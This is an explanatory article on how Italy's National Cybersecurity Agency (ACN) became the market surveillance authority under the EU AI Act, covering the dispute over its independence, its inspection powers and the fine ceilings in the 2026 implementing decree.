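# Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) as the market surveillance authority for AI

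## From cybersecurity agency to AI authority, 2021 to early 2026

The Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale (ACN) is Italy's national cybersecurity agency. Since October 2025 it has also been the country's general market surveillance authority for artificial intelligence, under Law 132/2025. Its job in this role is to check whether AI systems on the market or in use comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI systems and models, and to act when they do not. ACN received the powers to inspect, give orders and fine only with Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 (the 2026 decree), in force since 23 October 2026.

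### The agency before AI

Decree-Law 82/2021 created ACN in June 2021, and Parliament converted the decree into permanent law that August. ACN has legal personality and runs its own organisation and accounts, but it is under the Prime Minister, who appoints and can dismiss its director general. By contrast, Parliament elects the members of the Garante, Italy's independent data protection authority, and no minister can direct them. This difference mattered little while ACN's work was defending networks, but it became the main point of contention once the government proposed to have the agency oversee AI as well.

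ACN's supervisory work rests on two laws. Decree-Law 105/2019 set up the national cybersecurity perimeter, which covers the public bodies and companies whose networks essential state functions depend on. ACN vets sensitive IT products before these organisations use them, and its 2025 tests found dozens of previously unknown flaws, according to its *Relazione annuale al Parlamento 2025* (2026). Legislative Decree 138/2024 (the NIS decree) applies much more widely. It implements NIS2, the EU directive on the cybersecurity of key organisations, and classifies them as "essential" or "important" entities by sector and size.

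More than 30,000 organisations declared themselves in scope when ACN opened registration. ACN checked the declarations and counted over 21,800 organisations in scope for 2025, including more than 4,000 manufacturers, more than 3,000 food businesses and more than 2,000 organisations each in energy, health and digital infrastructure. It received about 1,600 requests for relief under a safeguard clause and granted 31% of them. Once ACN tells an organisation that it is on the list, the organisation has nine months to begin reporting significant incidents and eighteen months to put basic security measures in place.

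NIS2 requires every member state to back these duties with maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher. Member states must also give authorities the power to issue binding instructions and order an end to infringements. In Italy, ACN holds these powers as the national NIS authority, but it plans to build up NIS supervision from January 2027. Up to the end of 2025, it had mostly registered organisations, written rules and answered questions (its help desk logged over 45,000 exchanges).

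ACN officials first review an organisation's documents, then inspect the organisation to check the documents' accuracy and collect further facts. In perimeter and cloud cases, they examine access rights, software vulnerabilities, out-of-date configurations, encryption, and whether the service would survive a failure. ACN has been developing a quality system for this work based on ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies.

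In 2025 ACN carried out only 15 inspections of test laboratories and opened only three others, two at organisations inside the perimeter and one at a cloud provider. The laboratories were seeking accreditation, and the cloud inspection was part of ACN's procedure for approving services to public bodies. Only the two perimeter inspections resemble market surveillance, in which the authority inspects firms that have not asked for it. The three main fields of inspection that ACN names do not include compliance with the NIS decree. Its inspection figures include no count of fines, so they do not show whether it imposed any.

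Some of the agency's work did involve AI. It assesses cloud-based AI services that suppliers offer to public bodies against its own cloud rules. It advises the government on "golden power" reviews, in which ministers can block corporate deals in strategic sectors or attach conditions to them; 85 of the notifications in 2025 concerned AI, and two of those ended in conditions. Since early 2025 its experts have also sat on the AI committee of UNINFO, the Italian standards body for information technology. All of this is security work, and none of it required ACN to decide, for example, whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly.

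### What the AI Act asks of a national authority

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 prohibits some practices, including inferring workers' emotions on the job, except for medical or safety reasons, and live biometric identification by police in public places, with narrow exceptions. High-risk systems may go on the market, but only under strict duties. A system is high-risk if Annex III lists its use (for example, in recruitment, policing, border control or the courts) or if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a machine or a medical device (Annex I). Most other systems face transparency duties or none.

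The duties fall mainly on providers, which develop AI systems or place them on the market, and deployers, which use them under their own authority. If a supermarket chain ranks job applicants with a program sold by a software company, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

The Act's enforcement system is modelled on EU product safety law. Rabitti and Bassan (2024), in *L'applicazione dell'AI Act in Italia e la tutela del consumatore*, note that the Act defines a market surveillance authority by reference to Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products. A market surveillance authority oversees AI systems and the firms behind them, while a notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify those systems. Every member state must have at least one of each, and must designate one market surveillance authority as its single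 point of contact on the Act for the EU and the public. The European Commission's AI Office handles most oversight of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

Three provisions of the Act limit Italy's choice of authority. Article 70 requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Article 74(6) generally makes financial supervisors responsible for the high-risk systems of banks and other regulated financial firms. Article 74(8) is stricter for high-risk systems in policing, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes, where the market surveillance authority must be the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence.

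### What Law 132/2025 settled and what it put off

The government brought its AI bill to the Senate on 20 May 2024, and the Senate passed it on 20 March 2025, according to a dossier of the Camera dei deputati, the lower house. The bill became Law 132 of 23 September 2025, which the Gazzetta Ufficiale published as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). It took effect on 10 October 2025, about two months after the AI Act's deadline for member states to name their authorities.

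Article 20 splits the work between two agencies. The Agenzia per l'Italia digitale (AgID), the government's digital agency, is the notifying authority and promotes innovation in AI. ACN is the market surveillance authority and single point of contact, responsible for supervising AI systems, "including inspection and sanctioning activities". Three financial supervisors remain responsible for their own field under Article 74(6): the Bank of Italy, the securities regulator CONSOB and the insurance regulator IVASS. They were not mentioned in the first draft of the bill but were added before it left the Senate.

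A committee at the Prime Minister's office coordinates the authorities. Its permanent members are the directors general of ACN and AgID and the head of the office's department for digital transformation. The heads of the financial supervisors join when the committee discusses matters within their remit. The Garante has no seat, and Article 20 only preserves its existing powers and those of the communications regulator AGCOM.

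ACN also received tasks that fit poorly with supervision. Under Article 20 it promotes the development of AI for cybersecurity, and it runs regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments for new systems) jointly with AgID. Under Article 23 it has representatives on the governing bodies of venture capital funds that may invest up to €1 billion in Italian companies in AI, cybersecurity and related fields. ACN will therefore inspect AI companies while helping to govern funds that invest in them. Article 6 exempts ACN's own cybersecurity work for national security from the law, though that work must still respect fundamental rights.

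Article 20 gave no detail on how ACN would inspect or impose fines. Article 24 left that to the government, which had twelve months from the law's entry into force to issue one or more legislative decrees, after hearing the parliamentary committees, the regions and local authorities, and the Garante. The decrees had to give the authorities all the supervisory, inspection and sanctioning powers in the AI Act, and the power to impose the fines in its Article 99. The market surveillance authority in particular had to be able to demand information from providers and prospective providers, inspect remotely or on site without warning, and check tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions. For the penalty procedure, Article 24 referred the government to the one that ACN already uses in cybersecurity cases. It also ruled out new funding, so the authorities had to manage with the staff and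 funds they had.

### The dispute over independence

Whether ACN was a sensible choice depends a good deal on how one reads the AI Act. Enforcing it as product safety law requires inspectors who can examine AI systems in detail, and a technical agency is a natural place for them. But ministries, police forces and public employers also deploy AI, so enforcing the Act as a fundamental rights law requires an authority that can rule against the government.

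The case for ACN starts from the first view. Law 132/2025 calls cybersecurity an "essential precondition" for the rights and principles the law protects, and ACN's annual report notes that attackers can make an AI system less reliable by altering how it behaves. Rabitti and Bassan, law professors at Roma Tre University, consider the choice legitimate if security is the most important interest, and they think the AI Act can be read that way. They also see why the government preferred agencies to independent authorities. In their account, the checks are technical but the national AI strategy remains political, and the EU made a partly similar choice when it placed its AI Office inside the Commission instead of founding a separate agency. A practical argument was that ACN already had inspectors and a penalty procedure, which a new body would have had to create, although ACN's experience was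 limited to 18 inspections in a year.

The Garante took the second view. In March 2024, less than two weeks after the European Parliament approved the AI Act, its president, Pasquale Stanzione, wrote to the Prime Minister and the speakers of both houses. The letter, *Segnalazione al Parlamento e al Governo sull'Autorità per l'i.a.* (Garante Privacy, 2024), argues that Article 70 requires independence because of the Act's concern with fundamental rights, and concludes that supervision should go to authorities that meet strict standards of independence. Stanzione asked that the Garante be given the role, arguing that Article 74(8) already reserved part of the field to data protection authorities and that the Garante had experience of automated decisions under data protection law. He added that choosing another authority would split the supervision of systems that process personal data, causing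 conflicts of competence and duplicate paperwork for firms and citizens.

The Garante was arguing for its own appointment, which is a reason to discount its view somewhat, but others without that interest also had doubts about ACN. The Hermes Center (2024), a digital rights group, wanted a new, dedicated independent authority with both technical and ethical expertise instead of ACN or the Garante. According to Rabitti and Bassan, the Garante was the alternative that most legal scholars favoured at the end of 2024. The two professors themselves held that independence had to be real as well as formal, and that this mattered much more for ACN than for AgID, whose approval of certifiers leaves room only for technical judgement.

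The professors also argued that if security is the reason for choosing ACN, its exclusive competence should cover security, while the sector authorities judge whether a use of AI discriminates, distorts competition or misleads consumers. Italian authorities have taken one another to court for more than a decade over unclear boundaries of this sort, and the professors wanted the law to set them in advance. Law 132/2025 does not set them, and makes ACN responsible for supervising AI systems in general. Yet ACN describes its own role as covering systems that pose risks to public security, digital infrastructure and the strategic interests of the state. Many Annex III systems, such as those for recruitment, fit that description badly.

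The Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe* (2024), dated 2 August, responded to the government's formal consultation on the bill. It was milder than the letter, giving a favourable opinion with conditions. The Garante took note of the government's choice of authorities and restated its March position. As a fallback, it asked for a seat on the coordination committee, access to any ACN or AgID case that raised data protection issues, and explicit designation for the systems in Article 74(8). Stanzione (2025), in *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, told the lower house that the bill had not taken up the Garante's remarks, and repeated the requests. None of them were included in the law.

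The European Commission's position is less clear, because accounts of it differ. The Commission sent Italy a detailed opinion on the bill on 4 November 2024, under the procedure by which member states submit draft technical rules for review. Agrati (2025) reports its warning that ignoring the remarks could lead to infringement proceedings. Rabitti and Bassan quote a sentence from the opinion requiring the designated authorities to be as independent as data protection authorities are under Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for policing. They take this as a minimum for ACN and AgID. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, does not mention independence and, relying on a record of the lower house, describes the opinion as being about a preference for data centres on Italian soil and labelling duties for AI-generated content that went beyond the AI Act.

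Both accounts can be right if the remark on independence was an observation and the formal objections concerned other matters. The quoted sentence also lists policing, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes, the fields covered by Article 74(8). The Commission was therefore probably restating the stricter test for those fields, not applying it to every AI supervisor.

If so, the objection to ACN is weaker in general than critics suggest, but stronger under Article 74(8). Article 70 concerns how an authority uses its powers. It does not expressly forbid an agency whose head the Prime Minister appoints, and ACN could in principle satisfy it by deciding cases without instructions. Article 74(8) leaves far less room because it concerns the authority's legal status, and ACN's status is clear enough. In the introduction to the agency's annual report, director general Bruno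 Frattasi thanks the government for its full support and for "directing" the agency's action. Law 132/2025 did not name the Garante or any other authority for the Article 74(8) systems, so the decree would have to deal with them.

The government offered little argument for choosing these two agencies. In an interview with the daily il Giornale, which the government's innovation department posted online, the interviewee was asked why they had been chosen over other bodies and began by calling it a political choice.

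### A year without powers

When Law 132/2025 took effect in October 2025, the AI Act's bans had applied since 2 February and its rules on penalties since August. ACN, now Italy's named supervisor, took up the parts of the role that needed no coercive powers. It joined the work of the AI Board, where the member states coordinate on the Act, and followed the drafting of the technical standards that market surveillance will rely on. But it could not yet fine companies for prohibited practices, and it had no Italian rules for inspecting companies under the Act. That month, Paolanti (2025) wrote in *Italy's Constitutional Gamble* that many provisions would stay undefined until the government adopted its decrees, and doubted that ACN and AgID could do the work without significant investment.

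In those months, the Garante could still use inspections and fines under data protection law against banned systems that processed personal data, as emotion recognition and biometric identification generally do. It could not enforce the AI Act's bans themselves, so it could not act against a manipulative system that used no personal data.

The duties for most high-risk systems were not due to start until August 2026, so ACN's lack of powers mattered less for them, and in July 2026 the EU postponed them further. The bans had no such grace period. The government used nearly all of the twelve months it had to adopt the decree. The draft, Government Act 421, was still before Parliament in late July 2026, when the Garante Privacy (2026) gave its opinion, and the final text is dated three days before the deadline. By the time the decree came into force, the bans had applied in Italy for more than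 twenty months.

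## How ACN supervises and inspects under the 2026 decree

The Council of Ministers gave the draft decree preliminary approval on 10 June 2026, and the government sent it to Parliament on 3 July. In the covering letter, printed with the draft in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the government asked the committees to start urgently even though four opinions were still missing: those of the regions and local authorities, the Garante, AgID and ACN itself, whose new powers the draft set out. The final decree appeared in the Gazzetta Ufficiale on 8 October and took effect on 23 October.

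The final decree has 54 articles, three more than the July draft, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026). The additions probably do not concern ACN's inspection powers. Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*, a November 2026 commentary on the final text, cites the same article numbers as the draft: Article 5 for the division of competences, Articles 14 to 16 for ACN and Article 17 for the financial supervisors. The new articles must therefore come after Article 17. The details given here of the articles it cites come from the July draft, and the government may have changed some of their wording since.

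### Who supervises what

ACN supervises every AI system that the decree does not assign to another authority.

| AI systems | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| All systems not listed below, including prohibited ones | ACN |
| Certain high-risk systems in banking, investment and insurance services | Bank of Italy, CONSOB or IVASS, depending on the service |
| High-risk systems in policing, border control, justice and elections | Garante |
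| AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I) | ACN jointly with the product's usual authority |
| Systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model underneath | The EU's AI Office |

The financial exception is narrow. The government's explanatory report says that, as Annex III now stands, the Bank of Italy is responsible for systems that assess creditworthiness and IVASS for those that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. That leaves CONSOB with no AI systems to supervise under the exception for now. ACN supervises a bank's customer service chatbot and the program the bank uses to choose staff, but it has to work with the financial supervisors on both.

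The Garante's role fills the gap that Law 132/2025 left under Article 74(8) of the AI Act. The Garante supervises Annex III systems in the fields listed in the table, as well as biometric systems used for those purposes. ACN remains responsible for lower-risk systems in the same settings and cooperates with the Garante on them.

This creates an odd boundary, because Article 74(8) refers only to high-risk systems. The Garante would supervise a police force that used live facial recognition within the AI Act's narrow exceptions. But if the force went beyond those exceptions, its use would be prohibited, and on a literal reading ACN would have to enforce the ban. An agency under the Prime Minister would then be acting against the state's own police, which is what worried critics of ACN's independence. *Osservatorio 2 2026* (2026) lists a separate government draft on police use of AI, Government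 Act 418, so other rules may also apply to such a case.

For products such as machines and medical devices, the AI Act normally leaves supervision to the authorities that already check them. A member state may choose another authority if it coordinates with the existing ones, and Italy took this option. Under the draft, ACN and the product authority carry out their checks jointly, and a product authority that finds an AI system in a product must promptly tell ACN. If they disagree about which of them is competent, the ministry for enterprises convenes the administrations concerned to settle the matter.

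The last row of the table depends on EU law. Under Article 75 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the AI Office supervises a system if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, as with most well-known chatbots. ACN still supervises a Turin start-up that builds a product on another company's model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the AI Office's competence exclusive and extending it to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. That proposal led to the Omnibus regulation of July 2026. The Italian draft defines the boundary between ACN and the AI Office only by reference to Article 75, so amending that article moves the boundary without any change to the Italian decree.

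### What other authorities asked for

Two authorities commented on this division in July 2026, and neither asked the government to change it. The Garante adopted its opinion on 14 July and announced it in its newsletter on 29 July. Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026) is favourable, with four conditions. The Garante asked to issue guidelines in its own field, as the other authorities could, and to use its existing penalty procedure. It also asked to take part in sandbox projects that process personal data, as the AI Act already requires.

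The fourth condition concerned the certification of biometric systems for the police or immigration authorities. When such a system needs outside certification, the AI Act makes the market surveillance authority the certifier. In Italy that would be the Garante, and the draft did not specify who would be liable for a faulty assessment. The Garante could also later have to investigate a system it had certified.

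The Garante did fairly well compared with what it had requested in 2024. The draft named it for the Article 74(8) systems and required ACN and AgID to arrange information-sharing with it, though this is less than the access to individual cases it had wanted. It still had no seat on the coordination committee, which gained some importance in the draft because it can set a common approach for the authorities' cooperation agreements and guidelines.

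Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also wanted to join that committee. Its president, Saverio Valentino, told two committees of the lower house on 22 July that the decree should expressly include the AGCM whenever a discussion touched on its work (*Memoria del Presidente dell’Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato*). He based his argument on the AGCM's experience with AI companies, at a time when ACN did not yet have any AI Act cases. The AGCM also enforces consumer law, and between December 2025 and April 2026 it had closed proceedings against DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova over how they warned users about invented answers, after the companies made commitments. It had also ordered interim measures to restore rival chatbots' access to WhatsApp, before the European Commission took over that case.

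I find no reason in the draft for including the financial supervisors but not the AGCM, whose work on AI was further advanced.

As Studio Cataldi describes it, the final decree keeps the draft's division of competences, including the areas assigned to the Garante. Nobody had contested that division in July, so keeping it does not show whether the government accepted the narrower requests.

### What ACN can demand and inspect

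Article 15 of the draft decree does not list all of ACN's powers, but gives the agency those in the AI Act and in Articles 14 and 16 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. The EU wrote that regulation mainly for physical goods, but the AI Act extends it to all AI systems and to everyone with duties under the Act. ACN can therefore use the same powers on an employer that uses a hiring program as on the company that sells it.

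ACN can require companies to hand over technical documents, data and information about their supply chain, and to give access to embedded software where it needs this to check compliance. Providers of high-risk systems must also give ACN full access to their documentation and to the data they used to train, validate and test those systems. ACN can obtain this access remotely, for example through a direct software connection.

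ACN can obtain a high-risk system's source code only through a reasoned request, and only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. These conditions may hinder ACN less than they appear to, because a trained model's behaviour depends largely on its data and learned parameters, and inspectors can often learn more by testing the model than by reading its code.

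Inspectors can arrive without warning and enter premises that a company uses for business. They can also obtain a product under a false identity and take it apart to look for violations. For software, this could mean subscribing to a service as an ordinary customer and running test cases through it. The AI Act allows ACN to conduct both inspections and such testing remotely.

Providers that test high-risk systems on real people before putting them on the market must first submit a plan to the market surveillance authority. Under the AI Act, the plan generally counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. Article 15 of the draft lets ACN check how providers run these tests, including through unannounced inspections, and the AI Act allows it to suspend or stop the tests.

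The draft provides for cooperation between ACN and the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's police force for financial crime. In product cases, ACN can also call on the customs agency and the product authorities' local offices. This help could matter as much as any legal power because ACN has so little inspection experience.

Article 14 also makes ACN responsible for a national register of high-risk systems that serve as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Of ACN's new duties, this is the closest to its cybersecurity work.

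Under the draft, the financial supervisors can write their own rules on how they use their powers, while ACN can only propose its rules, which the Prime Minister then adopts by decree. This difference is relevant to the independence dispute.

### What opens a case and how it can end

Article 16 of the draft lists four ways a case can begin: a report of a serious incident, a complaint that is not manifestly unfounded, a referral from another authority, or a check ACN starts itself. Serious incidents include deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk system must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, but within 10 days if someone has died and within two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

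Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the AI Act can complain to ACN, whether or not the system affected them personally. Neither the Act nor the draft sets a deadline for ACN to reply, and ACN's director general decides the procedure. Customers of banks and insurers can also take disputes about high-risk systems that the financial supervisors oversee to the existing financial ombudsman bodies.

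ACN's next step depends on the problem. The main procedure, set out in Article 79 of the AI Act, covers systems that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. ACN evaluates the system and, if it breaks the rules, orders the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Article 80 covers providers that wrongly claim an Annex III system is not high-risk. Article 82 lets ACN demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Article 83 covers formal failings, such as a missing CE marking or registration. Companies may also face fines or a public statement of their violation.

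### An invented case: the recruitment tool

The duties for recruitment systems begin in December 2027, according to BitMAT's *AI Act*. Suppose that in January 2028 a software company in Turin starts selling a program that scores job applications, and a supermarket chain in Bologna uses it. The launch date matters because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

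A 54-year-old applicant receives five rejections from the chain, each within minutes, and suspects that the program marks down older people. On 3 April she complains to ACN. ACN handles the case because recruitment is an Annex III use outside the Garante's field. The Garante could still open a case under data protection law, particularly if nobody at the chain reviewed the scores. Article 40 of the draft separately requires a person with real authority to make the final hiring decision.

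ACN first asks the software company for its technical documentation and training data. It also asks the chain for the program's logs, which the chain must keep for at least six months. Because the complaint concerns discrimination, ACN must also involve the authorities that protect fundamental rights if it identifies a risk to those rights. Its inspectors then submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. The older applicants consistently score lower, and the training data contains few successful candidates over 50. These tests are enough to establish whether the program discriminates by age, so ACN has no grounds to ask for the source code.

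If the company had registered the program as not high-risk, ACN would also use Article 80. The company would be unlikely to defend that classification successfully, because the Act always treats an Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk, and scoring applicants on their personal characteristics is profiling.

On 17 July ACN sends the company its findings. Companies must have at least 10 working days to respond, except in urgent cases, so this one has until 31 July. ACN considers the reply and on 4 September orders the company to correct the program or withdraw it. The Act allows at most 15 working days to comply, so the company has until 25 September. It must apply the correction everywhere it sells the program in the EU. Because the company also has customers in France, ACN informs the Commission and the other member states.

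Three weeks is little time to rebuild a data set, retrain a model and test it again. The company would probably have to suspend sales during this work, unless it had started in July, when it saw the findings. If it meets the deadline with a program that passes ACN's tests, the corrective procedure ends.

If it does not, ACN must take provisional measures, such as banning the program from the Italian market, and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months of receiving the notice (by 2 January 2029 if they receive it on 2 October 2028), the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take appropriate measures too. If one does object, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the measure is justified.

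In this example, five months pass between the complaint and ACN's order, but the Act would have allowed a much longer investigation, because its strict deadlines start only once ACN has found a violation. The order does not give the applicant a job or compensation. To get either, she would have to sue the supermarket chain, and ACN's findings could help her case if she can obtain them.

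## Fines and other penalties under the 2026 decree

Separately from any order to correct or withdraw an AI system, ACN can punish the company behind it with a fine or, for a minor breach, a milder penalty. The amounts and rules described here come from Articles 19 to 24 of the July 2026 draft, as the Senato della Repubblica printed it. The final decree may have renumbered these articles and changed some details. The maximum fines were the same in the June version, Governo italiano's *Schema di decreto legislativo*.

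### Maximum fines

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three levels of maximum fine. Each is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Italy kept the top and bottom levels but divided the middle one according to who breaks the rules.

| Breach | EU maximum | Italian maximum (July draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
| Duties of providers of high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |
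| Duties of authorised representatives, which act in the EU for foreign providers | €15 million or 3% | €12 million or 2% |
| Duties of importers | €15 million or 3% | €10 million or 2% |
| Duties of distributors | €15 million or 3% | €7 million or 1% |
| Duties of deployers of high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €1 million or 0.5% |
| Duties of certification bodies (AgID imposes these fines) | €15 million or 3% | €3 million or 1.5% |
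| Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine | €15 million or 3% | €5 million or 1.5% |
| False, incomplete or misleading information to authorities or certifiers | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million or 1% |

The draft sets no minimum fine for any of these breaches. Law 689/1981, Italy's general law on administrative penalties, sets a default minimum of €10, so in practice ACN can set a fine as low as it thinks right.

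Within the middle level, only providers of high-risk systems still face the full EU maximum. Deployers receive the largest cut. The government's explanatory report gives the general reason that penalties should be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, but also balance innovation against the public interest. It does not explain individual figures, such as why a distributor faces a fixed maximum seven times higher than a deployer's. The draft also adds fines for some breaches that Article 99 does not list, including a provider's failure to report a serious incident and a deployer's failure to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights.

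It is unclear whether the AI Act allows lower national maximums. Article 99 leaves the rules on penalties to member states, but it also provides that the breaches it lists "shall be subject to" fines of up to €15 million. That figure could be a limit that no state may exceed, or a maximum that every national authority must be able to impose. If every authority must be able to impose it, Italy's lower maximums conflict with the Act. They would also be hard to reconcile with Law 132/2025, which required the government to give the authorities the power to impose the fines in Article 99.

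Italian companies may have heard only the EU figures. In August, Feleppa (2026) warned them in *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza* of fines of up to €15 million for transparency breaches, three times the fixed sum in the draft decree.

Until the postponed high-risk duties begin in 2027, ACN can fine companies mainly for prohibited practices, transparency breaches and false information. *Ai Act, cosa è cambiato dal 2 dicembre?* (Tremolada, 2026) reports that since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems used to make non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material.

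All these fines apply only if the conduct is not a crime. Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, on police use of AI, also introduced criminal penalties and extended companies' liability for offences, according to *Italy's AI framework* (Fragala). *Intelligenza artificiale* (Ferrari, 2026), a commentary by a partner at the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the June draft of that decree made it a crime to develop, sell or professionally use a high-risk system without adequate safety measures or human oversight, if this put lives, public safety or state security in real danger. If the final text kept this offence, prosecutors, not ACN, will handle some of the most dangerous cases.

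### How ACN sets the amount

ACN must apply the criteria in Article 99(7) of the AI Act. They include:

- how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how much harm it did
- whether the company acted deliberately or negligently, and what it gained
- whether it reported the breach itself, cooperated and tried to limit the harm
- the company's size and market share
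- fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same breach or the same activity

The Italian draft adds its own criterion, whether the company broke a formal or a substantive duty, but does not define either term. A missing CE marking on a system that otherwise meets the requirements would presumably breach a formal duty, while a lack of human oversight would breach a substantive one.

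Turnover means the total in the company's last approved annual accounts. If ACN fined a company in March 2029, those would probably be the 2027 accounts, because Italian companies usually approve their accounts in the spring. The draft refers to the turnover of "the company or entity", whereas the AI Act refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", which in EU competition law can mean a whole corporate group. The draft does not settle whether group turnover counts, which could make a very large difference for the Italian subsidiary of a multinational.

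The draft halves the maximum fines for individuals who have duties under the Act, such as self-employed developers. The explanatory report gives individuals' more limited means as the reason, and adds that a company's managers and shareholders do not face fines for the company's breaches.

Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets, get a different concession. Their maximum fine is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage, rather than the higher. The draft extends this to innovative start-ups. A self-employed developer with a turnover of €80,000 who benefited from both concessions would face a maximum fine of €600 for a transparency breach.

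Under the SME rule, the maximum fine rises steeply once a company is too large to qualify. A company with 200 employees and a turnover of €45 million can be fined up to €3.15 million for a prohibited practice. A company with 300 employees and a turnover of €60 million can be fined up to €35 million, more than half its annual turnover. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the rule to somewhat larger firms, but the Italian draft mentions only SMEs and innovative start-ups.

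### The same breach by two firms

Suppose two companies each sell a customer service chatbot that does not reveal it is a machine. One has a turnover of €400 million, and the other is an SME with a turnover of €20 million. The maximum fine for this breach is €5 million or 1.5% of turnover, whichever is higher, but for SMEs the lower figure applies. The first company could therefore be fined up to €6 million, and the SME up to €300,000.

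Under the EU ceilings, the maximums would be €15 million and €600,000. The June version of the decree left some doubt about the second figure because it referred SMEs to the AI Act's rule without specifying which ceilings to use. The July version specifies the Italian ones.

The same calculation gives these results for other breaches:

| Breach | Firm with €400 million turnover | SME with €20 million turnover |
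|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million | €1.4 million |
| High-risk duties, as provider | €15 million | €600,000 |
| High-risk duties, as deployer | €2 million | €100,000 |
| False information | €7.5 million | €200,000 |

A deployer that misleads ACN risks a heavier penalty than it would for breaking the high-risk rules.

### Public bodies

The AI Act requires each member state to decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies. The draft's articles on penalties contain no rule on this. But the decree as a whole applies to deployers, the explanatory report expressly includes public authorities among them, and the penalty articles do not exempt them.

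ACN can therefore probably fine a ministry or a city council, but a public body could argue in court that Italy never decided to what extent public bodies can be fined, as the Act requires. Public bodies generally have no turnover, so the fixed sums would apply: €1 million for breaching a deployer's duties for high-risk systems and €35 million for a prohibited practice.

### Orders and public statements

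For breaches that cause little harm or danger, ACN can choose a non-monetary penalty instead of a fine. If the breach is ongoing, ACN can order the company to end it and not repeat it, and can specify what to do and by when. If the breach is over, ACN can issue a public statement that describes the breach and names the company. The draft also mentions warnings, but has no detailed rules on them.

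A company that misses the deadline in an order faces a fine up to a third higher than it would have received for the original breach. If ACN would have fined the larger chatbot company €900,000, it could now impose up to €1.2 million. The increased fine cannot exceed the normal maximum, which is €6 million for this company. That limit will rarely matter, because ACN can use these orders only for minor breaches.

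ACN needs few resources to issue a public statement, which could hurt a well-known brand more than a modest fine would. The statement will probably have less effect on a supplier the public has never heard of.

### From charges to appeal

ACN first notifies the company of the charges and later issues a decision with reasons. The draft takes the steps and time limits in between from ACN's existing regulation on cybersecurity penalties, under Article 17(4-quater) of Decree-Law 82/2021, whereas AgID has to write its own regulation.

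Law 689/1981 applies where the draft has no rule of its own. By default, it gives a company 30 days to submit a written defence and ask for a hearing, and it bars fines more than five years after a breach unless the authority has interrupted that period. The draft excludes Article 16 of this law, which normally lets an offender close a case early by paying a third of the maximum fine. ACN therefore has to assess each case and set the amount itself. Under Article 16, the larger chatbot company could have paid €2 million and avoided a decision.

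ACN must promptly publish an extract of each penalty decision on its website. If the company appeals, ACN adds a note of the appeal and later of its outcome. It must leave out the company's name if publication would:

- reveal personal data to an extent out of proportion to the breach
- create a cybersecurity risk or harm a criminal investigation
- cause disproportionate harm that can be determined

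The last exception could remove much of the rule's effect, since most companies can argue that bad publicity will drive away customers. The public will learn more about enforcement if ACN interprets the exception narrowly. ACN must also report to the Commission every year on all fines under the Act, including those from the other Italian authorities.

The AI Act guarantees companies an effective remedy in court, but the draft's penalty articles do not specify which court. Under Law 689/1981, a company normally has 30 days to challenge a fine before an ordinary civil court, although administrative courts hear appeals against the fines of several Italian regulators. The first companies that ACN fines may have to litigate which court has jurisdiction before they can contest the fine itself.

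### Conduct before 23 October 2026

ACN almost certainly cannot fine a company for conduct that ended before the decree took effect. The draft's penalty articles do not address past conduct, but Article 1 of Law 689/1981 allows administrative penalties only if the law providing for them was in force at the time of the breach. Article 99 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025, but it requires member states to set penalty rules and does not itself give ACN the power to fine.

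An employer that used banned emotion recognition on its staff from February 2025 to September 2026 escapes a fine under the AI Act. If the employer continued into November, ACN can fine it for the period from 23 October, but probably cannot count the earlier months when considering how long the breach lasted.

The gap also covers the first weeks of the transparency duties, which began on 2 August 2026. But companies with systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking AI-generated content, as Tremolada notes. ACN already had the power to fine when that deadline arrived and when the new deepfake ban took effect.

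### Deterrence and proportionality

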